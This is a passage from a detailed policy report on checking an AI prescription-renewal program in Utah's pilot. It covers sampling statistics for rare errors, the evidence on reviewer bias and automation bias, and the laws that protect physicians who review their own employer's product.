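Rarer errors are even harder to find. Suppose the program makes one serious error in every 500 renewals and reviewers catch half of them. Each file then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that reviewers catch, so their chance of catching at least one in 250 files is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22 percent. Almost four times out of five, they would report no serious errors. Even perfect reviewers would have only a 39 percent chance of finding one, because 250 files often wouldn't contain any. Including the next 1,000 files raises the 22 percent to about 71 percent, but reviewers will check those files only after the program has issued the prescriptions.

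The amended contract helps by counting each medication group separately. If physicians read 2,250 files across nine groups, they have roughly a 90 percent chance of catching at least one such error. But finding no errors in a single group would rule out only error rates above 1.2 percent for that group, and that evidence is weaker if some patients renew several drugs.

In the last phase, physicians will read only 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. If they read 10 percent and catch half of the serious errors in that sample, they would find, on average, one of every 20 serious errors the program makes. If they read 5 percent, they would find one in 40. At 1,000 renewals a month and one serious error in 500, the program would make about 24 serious errors in a year, and there would be about a 30 percent chance that monthly samples of 10 percent revealed none of them. Complaints and calls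 from pharmacists might reveal some of the errors that reviewers miss. A sample of this size can show that a program has become much worse, but it is a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors.

Small samples also make pass marks unreliable. HealthDay reported that Nolla's physicians will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. If Nolla's 95 percent agreement threshold applied to one prescription for each of those patients, a program with a true agreement rate of 91 percent would pass about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 97 percent would fail about one time in twelve.

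### Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care visits

Doctronic's earlier comparison of its program with clinicians (*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, by Hayat and seven colleagues) raises similar questions about what counts as agreement. According to the summary in Doctronic's proposal, the program's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of the 500 visits, but the treatment plans aligned in 99.2 percent.

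The program and the clinician had different top diagnoses in about 95 visits, but their treatment plans did not align in only 4. So in at least 91 visits, the study counted their plans as aligned even though they disagreed about what was most likely wrong with the patient. One reasonable explanation is that many urgent-care complaints get much the same treatment. Whether a patient has a cold or mild sinusitis, the advice may well be rest, fluids and a visit to a doctor if things get worse. If so, a high rate of alignment is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of how well the program tells one illness from another.

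The proposal's summary does not define alignment. It could mean the same drug at the same dose, or only that the two plans do not contradict each other. Researchers could test how demanding the definition was by having the same judges score each of the program's plans against a clinician's plan for a different patient. If the judges called 70 percent of these mismatched pairs aligned, 99.2 percent would be much less impressive.

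It also matters who judged the cases, and the company reviewed them itself. The summary mentions an "expert review" of the visits with different diagnoses but does not identify the experts or their employer, or state whether they knew which diagnosis came from the program. Hiding that information from the judges (blinding) is important because someone who hopes the program will succeed can easily find its answer more thorough. Blinding works only if the judges can't recognise the program's writing style, so both answers would also need to be in the same format.

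The experts preferred the program's diagnosis in 36.1 percent of the visits where the diagnoses differed, or roughly 35 visits. In the summary, Doctronic does not divide the other 60 or so into ties and wins for the clinician, so a reader cannot tell from it which side did better overall. Doctronic also reported no "clinical hallucinations" in the 500 visits. By the same shortcut as before, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

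Even if this study had no flaws, it would have been limited evidence for the Utah pilot, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. A program that reliably recognises a urinary infection might still fail to check whether a patient on blood-pressure tablets has had a recent kidney test.

### Measuring the program better

Phase one is a good time to collect better evidence, because a physician has to read every file anyway. The simplest change would be for physicians to read the patient's replies and the Surescripts record, then choose to renew, refuse or ask for more information, before they see the program's recommendation. Doctronic could do this with a random half of the files. If physicians agreed with the program 91 percent of the time when they saw its answer first and 84 percent when they did not, the difference would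 be an estimate of how much the program was influencing them.

These physicians would still depend on the program's questions. To test those questions, a physician could interview a small number of patients without seeing the history the program took, then compare the two histories. The patient's regular health record would also help, since it might contain a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. The State of Utah slides list improved requirements for such records among the pilot's enhancements.

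A second physician should reread a random selection of agreements as well as disagreements, without knowing which are which. The overlap between the errors the two readers find gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reader finds 6 faulty renewals and the second finds 4, of which 2 are the same. The second reader has found a third of the first reader's errors. If the second reader also found a third of all errors, there are about 12 in total. The two readers have found 8, so about 4 remain. This method assumes that the readers miss errors independently. Two physicians reading the same incomplete history will tend to miss the same errors, so the true number will probably be higher.

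Planted error cases directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Someone outside the company writes realistic files that contain a known mistake and mixes them with the real ones. One file might include a recommendation to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus, for a patient whose answers mention that she is pregnant. The system would have to stop prescriptions from the planted files from reaching a pharmacy, whatever the reviewer decided. If the reviewers caught 27 of 30 planted errors, their catch rate would be 90 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 73 to 98 percent. The calculations above could then use this measured rate instead of the guess of one half.

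Reviewers who know about planted cases may read more carefully than usual, and the cases can include only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Planted cases also differ from the outside testing Utah has already received, which looked for ways a hostile user could manipulate the program and does not show whether a tired physician would notice an ordinary mistake. Utah has people who could write the cases. The slides list an advisory group that includes practising clinicians, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has recruited outside evaluators for its newer pilots.

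Patients' outcomes matter more than reviewers' opinions of their files. Researchers could phone patients a month after a renewal to ask about side effects and hospital visits, and compare them with similar patients who renewed through a clinic. The results could favour Doctronic, because patients who can renew easily may be less likely to run out of tablets. But serious harm is rare and may take years to appear, so a few hundred patients would be too few to detect it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most outcome measures would come in later phases. For the third phase, Doctronic's proposal adds measures including customer satisfaction, which reveals little about safety because patients may be pleased with a quick renewal that a careful physician would have refused.

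Finally, the state should set the rules before it sees the results. It would have to decide how to count split decisions and requests for more information, how many files to review in each medication group, and what rate of serious error to accept. It should also decide which changes to the program require a new count. If Doctronic adjusts the program to approve more of the cases it now escalates, the old agreement rate will not apply to the new approvals. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny the original received.

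Fixed rules would also make clear how many files must be reviewed to reach a given level of certainty. To show with 95 percent confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals, Doctronic would need physicians to review about 3,000 files and find no serious errors, assuming they miss none. If they miss half of the serious errors, they would need to review about 6,000 files and find none.

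## How employment and working conditions affect a reviewer's judgement

Suppose a physician approves an amlodipine renewal file that contains a mistake. The physician may have noticed the problem but given the program the benefit of the doubt because its owner pays the physician's salary. Or the physician may have missed it because this was the fiftieth file of the afternoon and the program had already recommended renewal. Replacing the physician with an outsider removes the financial conflict but does little about the workload or the influence of the program's recommendation.

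Nobody appears to have run an experiment on salaried physicians who check their own employer's AI, so the evidence comes from related work, such as testifying in court, reading X-rays and testing drugs. Some of it applies to these physicians much better than the rest.

### Experts hired by one side

The clearest evidence that experts' judgement can shift depending on who pays them comes from forensic psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' files and deceived them about who was paying. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The experts first attended free training in two standard tools, a psychopathy checklist and the Static-99, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will offend again. Three weeks later they returned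 to score files at $100 each for what they believed was a real legal case. A lawyer talked to them for about 15 minutes, telling some that he acted for the prosecution and others that he acted for the defence. They all then scored the same three offenders, and only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

On the psychopathy checklist, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored each offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. In 29 percent of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary error would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. The largest effect size was *d* = 0.85, meaning the gap between the two groups' averages was 85 percent of the typical spread of scores within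 a group. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time. The effect was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's discretion.

Not every expert's scoring was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But neither experience nor specialty predicted whose would be, so a company could not solve the problem by hiring senior people. It could not rely on asking experts about their bias either. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) report in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that the experts knew about this bias in general but often did not see their own. When asked who was most vulnerable, public-sector experts named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

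A similar shift could matter a great deal to a vendor, because the agreement rate depends on how doubtful a file must seem before a reviewer questions it. Suppose reviewers' doubts about renewal files follow a bell curve, and neutral reviewers question the most doubtful 9 percent. A neutral reviewer would presumably fall about midway between two opposing sides, so working for one side might shift a reviewer's judgement by half of the largest effect, or about 0.43 standard deviations. If working for the vendor made reviewers that much more lenient, they would question only about 4 percent of files. The agreement rate would rise from 91 to 96 percent, above the 95 percent mark in Nolla's contract, without any improvement in the program. No one has measured such a shift at Nolla or Doctronic, and the real one could be larger or close to zero.

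A vendor's physician could be more or less biased than the forensic experts were. A forensic expert knows that the other side can hire an expert too, whereas a vendor's physician risks harming a patient and losing their licence. But the forensic experts got only one short talk and a few hundred dollars, while a salaried reviewer may depend on the company for years and learns about the program from the people who built it.

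A newer experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), found a weaker effect. In it, 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assessed the same ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse. They were randomly assigned to receive instructions from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly by employer (*p* = 0.06), but the evidence they picked as most important did (*p* = 0.047), with the defence's experts choosing more points against the allegation. On a scale from −1 to +1, the gap between the two opposing sides was 0.19. The two *p*-values are so close that the contrast between a biased choice of evidence and unbiased ratings may be due to chance. Each side's instructions also contained arguments for its case, so the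 participants differed in the arguments they had been given as well as in who had hired them.

Otzipka and Volbert also asked about half of the participants to compare rival explanations in a structured table, a method intelligence analysts use to counter bias. The table made no significant difference. A vendor that gives its physicians a checklist may get more uniform reviews, but it shouldn't assume the checklist has removed their loyalty to the company.

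### Readers chosen because they agree

Random assignment makes these experiments convincing, but it also makes them unlike employment at a vendor. A vendor interviews reviewers and decides whose contracts to renew, and physicians decide where to apply. This selection could produce a lenient group of reviewers even if none of them changed their mind for money.

Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised in places with the death penalty. About 68 percent would take a capital case from the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9 percent would work for the defence but refuse the prosecution. They opposed the death penalty more strongly, averaging 2.0 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale of support. None would work only for the prosecution. By the same logic, a physician who thinks software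 should never renew heart drugs is unlikely to apply for a job reviewing such renewals at Doctronic.

X-ray readers chosen by one side in a lawsuit can reach very different findings from outside readers, as happened in asbestos cases in the United States. Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins (2004) asked six consultants to reread chest X-rays that plaintiffs' lawyers had used to support claims. Both groups of readers held the same federal certification. The lawyers' readers had found abnormal lung tissue in 95.9 percent of 492 films, while the consultants found it in 4.5 percent of their 2,952 readings, according to AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*.

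The 95.9 percent is less damning than it looks, because Gitlin's group had gathered films that the lawyers' readers had already called positive. A figure near 100 was almost guaranteed, and it does not show how often those readers find disease. One plaintiffs' lawyer said that his firm's readers find asbestos damage in only about 15 percent of cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Part I*. The 4.5 percent is more informative, because it means that outside readers rarely confirmed a finding on which somebody had built a lawsuit. But the study had its own conflict of interest, since a lawyer who defended asbestos companies helped to start it. Writing from the federal institute that certifies the readers, Attfield and Petsonk (2004) pointed out in *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis* that no gold standard exists for these readings, so nobody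 can prove which group was right. They urged users to pay attention to how readers are selected and to use more than one.

Many of the lawyers' readers may well have been sincere. The radiologist Leonard Berlin told AuntMinnie that an attorney who finds a "friendly" reader will call that reader again, whether the over-reading comes from ignorance or a worse motive. Discussing black lung, a disease of coal miners, the University of Pennsylvania ethicist Matt McCoy likewise told The Hospitalist that it can be impossible to tell whether money changes a doctor's behaviour or the behaviour attracts the money.

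Black lung records offer partial evidence of how employment affects a reviewer's judgement. Friedman, De and colleagues, in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications* (2021), analysed 63,780 X-ray readings by 264 physicians in the federal compensation program for miners. The work resembles the review of renewals in that a reading takes five to ten minutes, follows written criteria and earns a fee. Physicians hired mostly by employers found no disease in 92.6 percent of readings, compared with 24.8 percent for physicians hired mostly by miners.

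The US Department of Labor commissions the first reading in each claim, often from physicians who at other times work for one of the parties. This makes it possible to see what the same kinds of physician did when a neutral body was paying:

| Physicians who had ever worked for | No disease found, Labor Department's reading | No disease found, later readings |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | 77.2% | 90.2% |
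| Miners | 52.3% | 48.4% |
| Gap | 24.9 points | 41.8 points |

When the government paid, about 60 percent of the gap between the two groups remained. The comparison is rough because the parties decide which films to have reread, so the later readings cover a different mix of films, and because 30 physicians had worked for both sides and count in both rows. A physician reading for the government may also hope for more work from coal companies. Still, the figures suggest that if Utah paid Doctronic's reviewers but Doctronic kept choosing them, much of any bias could remain. It is possible to change both who pays and who chooses, as researchers did when they tested a reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

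### Companies that test their own drugs

Most of medicine's data on sponsorship comes from drug research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the independent studies of some type of drug reported favourable efficacy results, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would be expected to do so.

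Flaws in method that reviewers routinely look for did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies randomised patients and concealed their assignment as well as the other studies did, and they were better at blinding. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsor can also get a good result without breaking any rule, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

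The pattern seems to have continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among the industry-funded trials it examined, results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) cites research by Ahn and colleagues in which a financial tie between the lead investigator and a drug company was associated with 3.57 times the odds of a positive trial. These comparisons cannot rule out the possibility that companies simply fund more promising drugs and better investigators.

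This evidence is about whole studies, so it is little help in predicting whether a physician will approve a single bad prescription renewal. It is more relevant to Doctronic's comparison of its program with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits, because the company could have chosen the question, the measure and the judges.

### When local readings hold up

The best evidence on the other side comes from cancer trials. In many of them, the physicians who treat the patients also read the scans and decide whether a tumour has grown. These local investigators often want the drug to work. As a check, a sponsor can pay for blinded independent central review, in which specialists elsewhere read the same scans without knowing who received the drug.

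Local and central readings often agree. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports that they differed for 8 of 147 patients in a trial of regorafenib against placebo for advanced cancer of the stomach and oesophagus. The hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients on the drug got worse divided by the rate on placebo, was 0.39 from the local readings and 0.40 from the central ones. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* (2026), a meta-analysis of 12 studies, also reports high agreement and few cases where the choice of reader changed the statistical conclusion.

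Central review is also expensive. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023) call it complex and costly in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, but they are employees of Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, and Roche would save money without it. Only 111 of the 237 phase III trials in *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (2025) used it. A vendor could fairly ask why its renewals need outside readers when more than half of those trials did not use central review.

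In *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (2012), Asger Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes, most of them fairly subjective. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent, so where blinded assessors would find 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded ones would find about 0.51.

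These findings conflict less than they seem to. The regorafenib trial was double-blind, so investigators who hoped the drug would succeed didn't know which patients were taking it and couldn't favour their scans. Investigators in such trials also measure tumours and apply fixed cut-offs, so their hopes have less influence than they would on a judgement about whether a patient seems better. Finally, the trials compare two groups, so if a reader is equally lenient with the drug and placebo groups, most of the error cancels out.

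Local readings are less reliable in trials without a comparison group. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, compared local and blinded central readings in uncontrolled cancer trials, in which every patient receives the drug. The local investigators overestimated the share of patients whose tumours responded.

An agreement rate is much more like that response rate than like a hazard ratio. It has no comparison group, so a reviewer's leniency directly raises it, and Doctronic's reviewers know that every recommendation comes from Doctronic's program. The cancer evidence is reassuring about tasks with a definite answer, such as checking whether the dose in the file matches the dose in Surescripts, but less so about judging whether a renewal is "clinically appropriate". It is also a weak test of how employment affects judgement,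 because local investigators usually work for a hospital, not the drug's maker.

It does suggest giving the agreement rate a comparison group. Doctronic could mix in recommendations that human clinicians had written from similar files, in the same format, without telling reviewers which were which. If reviewers approved 96 percent of the program's recommendations and 97 percent of the clinicians', the one-point difference would be more informative than either figure, because any general leniency would have raised both.

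### Reading after the program has answered

Hiding the payer's identity from reviewers does not correct automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

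Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent correctly when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, so bad suggestions left even them wrong more than half the time. The system was a sham with a high error rate, so these figures don't predict how often a reviewer in practice will miss a mistake. A reviewer who sees errors less often might be less alert to them.

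Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with sound recommendations scored 85 percent. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Every participant had completed a 20-hour course on AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that such training increases the benefit of AI support, but the training evidently did not fully protect these physicians from erroneous recommendations.

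Both of Qazi's groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals which suggests that it is. Correct AI advice helped the participants greatly, but incorrect advice pushed their accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to accept wrong output, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably protect them and can increase their trust in a bad recommendation.

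Specialists may be less influenced than other physicians by a program's suggestions, whether those suggestions are good or bad. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists, and much of the gain disappeared when the lists were biased. A vendor that hires general physicians to review renewals for many kinds of drugs should therefore expect some of them to rely on the program in the areas they know least.

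These results apply to a vendor's reviewers more directly than the courtroom studies do, because the participants were mostly clinicians judging AI output. However, the participants used the AI to help them solve a case, whereas a reviewer's whole task is to check it. Being told to check the AI may make reviewers more vigilant. But Dratsch and colleagues established trust with only 10 correct suggestions, and a physician at Doctronic might approve several hundred sound renewals before meeting a dangerous one.

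Physicians can also err by ignoring an AI that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without one scored 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. An independent reviewer with a low opinion of AI could lower the agreement rate without making anyone safer, and some patients would go without their tablets.

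### Minutes per file

The physicians in that trial spent about nine minutes on each case, 519 seconds with the model and 565 without. A routine renewal is simpler than a diagnostic case and should take less time. But at nine minutes per renewal, Doctronic's $4 fee would bring in about $27 an hour before expenses. If a physician costs the company $150 an hour, which is only an assumption, the fee covers 96 seconds of the physician's time.

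Neither Doctronic nor the state seems to have published how long a review takes. This figure would be useful because a signature does not show how much time the physician spent. In 2023, for example, ProPublica reported that physicians at the insurer Cigna signed off denials in about a second each. In 96 seconds, a physician can compare a dose with the Surescripts record and read a page of answers, but cannot telephone the patient.

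Having enough time for review matters most when the AI's output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer can see a wrong dose in the file but not a symptom that the program never asked about. Reviewers are therefore likely to defer when the program has failed to ask the right questions.

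An outside physician given the same file and the same 96 seconds would be in the same position as one employed by the vendor. An employer controls the pace of work as well as the pay. The vendor decides how many files make up a shift, whether a call to a patient counts as paid time, and whether the recommendation appears before the answers. An independent reviewer would be free of these pressures only if someone other than the vendor set both the workload and the salary. Utah could reduce some of these pressures without replacing anyone, for example by requiring a minimum time for complicated files and paid time for calls.

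### Telling people who pays

A cheaper remedy is disclosure. Doctronic could print a line on each renewal saying that the physician who checked it works for the company.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed high. These advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the arrangement than when they didn't. The volunteers discounted the advice, but too little, and ended up worse off than if they hadn't been told. The researchers suggested that advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect, and feel freer to do so when the listener has been warned.

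Later experiments complicated this result. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) put their finding in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In Sunita Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Disclosure may work better on people deciding whether to accept a conflict than on people who read about it afterwards.

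The disclosure would probably do little for a patient renewing amlodipine. The coin volunteers had glimpsed the jar, but most patients cannot judge for themselves whether a renewal is safe, so they have no initial judgement to adjust. Expert readers may struggle too. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* points out that journals rely on reviewers to recognise and correct for an author's bias, although nobody had tested whether they can.

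A regulator could use the information better, because it can order a second reading. Besides the employer's name, it would need to know whether the company pays reviewers by the file, whether they own shares, how many reviewers the company has let go, and what those reviewers' disagreement rates were. Given Sah and Loewenstein's findings, a vendor that had to publish these terms might offer better ones. None of this helps a reviewer who overlooks a mistake because the program's answer looked right.

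### Testing the case directly

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could adapt the method of Murrie and colleagues and pay physicians to review the same set of renewal files, some with planted errors. They would tell a random half of the physicians that the vendor was paying and might offer more work, and the other half that the medical licensing board was paying. Within each half, they could also vary whether physicians saw the program's recommendation before deciding, which would let them compare the effect of employment with the effect of seeing the recommendation.

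The researchers would need about 290 readings of faulty files in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 70 percent. If each physician read ten faulty files, that would mean 29 physicians per group, or perhaps 40 to 45, because a physician who misses one faulty file is more likely to miss others. Either total would be smaller than the 108 experts in the forensic study. Finding out whether employment makes automation bias worse would take considerably more physicians.

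A short experiment still could not reproduce the influence of years of salary, a grant of shares or a friendship with the people who built the program. To detect that influence, the state would have to rely on a blind second review of a random sample of Doctronic's real files by physicians the company did not choose.

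## Legal protection for physicians who review their own employer's product

A Doctronic reviewer might conclude that the program renews lisinopril for too many patients who have had no recent kidney test. The reviewer can refuse those renewals, and each refusal is binding as long as a physician must approve every renewal in advance. The company then decides what happens to the reviewer. It could change the program, or it could send the files to someone who refuses fewer of them. Nobody seems to have accused Doctronic of reassigning files for this reason, but a patient who relies on the reviewer would want to know whether any law prevents it.

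Two bodies of American law come closest to protecting physicians who review their own employer's product. Many states restrict companies' control over medical decisions, and federal rules make the director of a clinical laboratory personally responsible for its results.

### How a company can influence its physicians

A company seldom needs to dismiss its physician reviewers to discourage them from refusing renewals. If they are contractors, it can offer fewer shifts to those who refuse the most, without giving a reason or leaving any record of a dispute.

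Pay can have a similar effect even when no one singles out a reviewer. If a vendor paid $3 a file, a physician who read 40 files an hour would earn $120, while one who telephoned several patients and finished only 20 would earn $60. A salaried physician with a target of 40 files an hour faces much the same pressure. Shares give a physician a stake in the program and also make it expensive to leave. If the shares vest evenly over four years, a physician who resigns in protest after two gives up half of them.

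The company designs the review form. If the form offers only "appropriate" and "inappropriate", a reviewer who wants a blood test before deciding must either overstate the doubt or hide it. The company also keeps the data, so a reviewer who suspects a recurring problem may see only their own files and would leave the job without the evidence. A confidentiality clause could then discourage the reviewer from describing the problem to anyone outside the company, and a noncompete clause could make similar work harder to find.

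### The ban on corporate practice of medicine

More than 30 US states have some form of ban on the corporate practice of medicine, according to Mondaq's *Under New Management?*. The bans are meant to ensure that only licensed clinicians own medical practices, employ physicians or direct medical care, because a company might put profit ahead of patients. The rules vary widely. Arizona lets most health professionals work for any kind of business, according to Legal 500's *Medical And Med Spa MSOs Across The West* (2026). California's ban is nearly a century old, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief in Defense of California’s Ban* (2026).

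A technology company that cannot own a medical practice in California can still manage one. A physician owns a professional corporation, which employs the clinicians and treats the patients. A separate management company, which investors can own, supplies the corporation with premises, software, billing and marketing for a fee. Lawyers often call the physician's company a "friendly" professional corporation, because the management company usually works with an owner it expects to cooperate. Many telehealth companies use this model, and the "Doctronic Physicians Group" in Doctronic's proposal to Utah may be an example.

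The arrangement is useful because few physicians have much training in payroll or insurance contracts. DLA Piper (2026) argues that in most states it satisfies the main concern behind the ban, because licensed professionals own the practice and control all clinical decisions. But a physician who owns the practice has little control if the management company can replace them as owner.

A case before California's Court of Appeal, *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, raises this problem in a dispute between a physician who owned a practice and a management company backed by private equity. The American Medical Association's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine* reports that the trial court found lay managers had improperly controlled a clinical aspect of the practice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a brief in the appeal on 30 March 2026. Sidley (2026)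 quotes his argument that a right to replace the owner with a doctor of the company's choice gives the company "undue control over a captive medical practice". Nixon Peabody (2026) reports his view that the right is unlawful even if the company never uses it, because it already divides the owner's loyalties. The California Medical Association instead asked the court to weigh all the facts of each arrangement.

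Bonta's position, like the Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest, does not require proof of a bad decision. It would be easier to enforce than the medical association's approach, because an investigator could find a breach by reading the contract. But the medical association's approach would be fairer to a company that wants a successor only if the owner dies or loses their licence.

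### Carbon Health

Carbon Health runs more than 80 clinics in eight states, 54 of them in California. On 26 June 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement with the company, its affiliated practices and its co-founder and former chief executive, Eren Bali. *Attorney General Bonta Announces First-of-Its-Kind Settlement* (2026) alleges that the management company could replace the physician who owned the clinics, but that the physician could not replace the company without risking the loss of the practice.

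The complaint describes several ways a vendor might influence its reviewers. The management company allegedly controlled clinicians' hiring, firing and pay and chose the medical equipment. It also controlled patient records, and the practices needed its consent for any contract over $1,000, according to the National Law Review's *Carbon Health Settlement Continues Pattern of Heightened California CPOM Enforcement* (2026). The practices could borrow only from the management company, at above-market rates.

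*California Attorney General's Corporate Practice of Medicine (CPOM) Settlement With Carbon Health* (Oppenheim, Phillips and Shimada, 2026) describes when the company could install a new owner. One trigger was the company's own finding that the physician's continued ownership would impair its ability to provide management services. That wording might have let it replace an owner who resisted its staffing plans. An owner who could be replaced this way would find it hard to defend a colleague the company wanted to dismiss.

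Carbon Health admitted none of this and told Fierce Healthcare that it strongly rejected any suggestion of wrongdoing (*Carbon Health agrees to revise contracts with its California clinics, pay penalties*). Its lawyers at Foley & Lardner point out in *California Attorney General Escalates Attack on PC-MSO Model* that the complaint does not allege any inappropriate medical care, and they suggest that a court might have decided differently. Bonta objected to the company's control itself, so the case offers no evidence that this control led to worse treatment.

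The proposed judgment, which needed approval from a state court and a federal bankruptcy court, would permanently bar Carbon Health from:

- management agreements that give the company "complete authority" over advertising, negotiations with insurers, the choice of medical equipment, and the hiring, dismissal and pay of clinicians;
- any ownership interest in a practice, including an option to acquire one for the company's own account;
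- loan agreements that force practices to borrow only from the company at above-market rates.

The companies also agreed to a $4.4 million penalty, and Bali agreed to a $100,000 penalty. Foley & Lardner note that most of the $4.4 million is an unsecured claim in Carbon Health's bankruptcy, so California may collect much less. The penalty against Bali may worry other founders more, because it shows that the state will pursue an executive personally.

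How much independence the physicians gain depends on the meaning of "complete authority". According to Bonta's announcement, they will have independent control over medical decisions and how the practices operate. But a management company that kept a veto over hiring, or set pay within a range, might claim that its own authority was less than complete. Oppenheim and colleagues also think the judgment does not rule out agreements that transfer a practice to another physician after defined events such as death or the loss of a licence.

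A vendor's reviewers would be better off if the owner of their practice could refuse a quota or keep a physician who disagreed with the program. But a vendor that is the practice's only customer can still threaten to take its business elsewhere. California also reserves the choice of medical equipment for physicians. If a renewal program counts as equipment, the practice should be free to replace it with a competitor's. A vendor that sets up a practice to run its own program would be unlikely to want that, and no court seems to have considered the problem.

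The ban probably also protects some kinds of review better than others. Refusing a lisinopril renewal is plainly a medical decision. Scoring last month's renewals to produce an agreement rate looks more like quality control, which a management company could claim is a business service. The reviewer may therefore have less protection when producing the figures that matter most to the vendor.

### Newer laws in California and Oregon

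Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 351 has barred management companies backed by private equity or hedge funds from interfering with clinical judgement. The law voids contract terms that allow such interference and lets the attorney general sue, according to Nixon Peabody. It may not cover a vendor owned by its founders or by venture capital funds, though the state's older ban would still apply. Guidance from the Medical Board of California is broader and requires the practice to keep control of clinical operations, staffing, finances and medical judgement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

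Oregon's SB 951, signed in June 2025, applies more directly to physicians who want to object. It voids certain noncompete and nondisclosure agreements, and a reviewer can speak more freely if the employer cannot enforce a promise of silence. The law also bars management companies from owning or controlling the practices they manage, and it restricts people from owning shares in both a practice and its management company. According to Mondaq, legislators limited the shareholding rule to people who hold a majority of the practice. New arrangements had to comply from January 2026, but existing ones have until January 2029.

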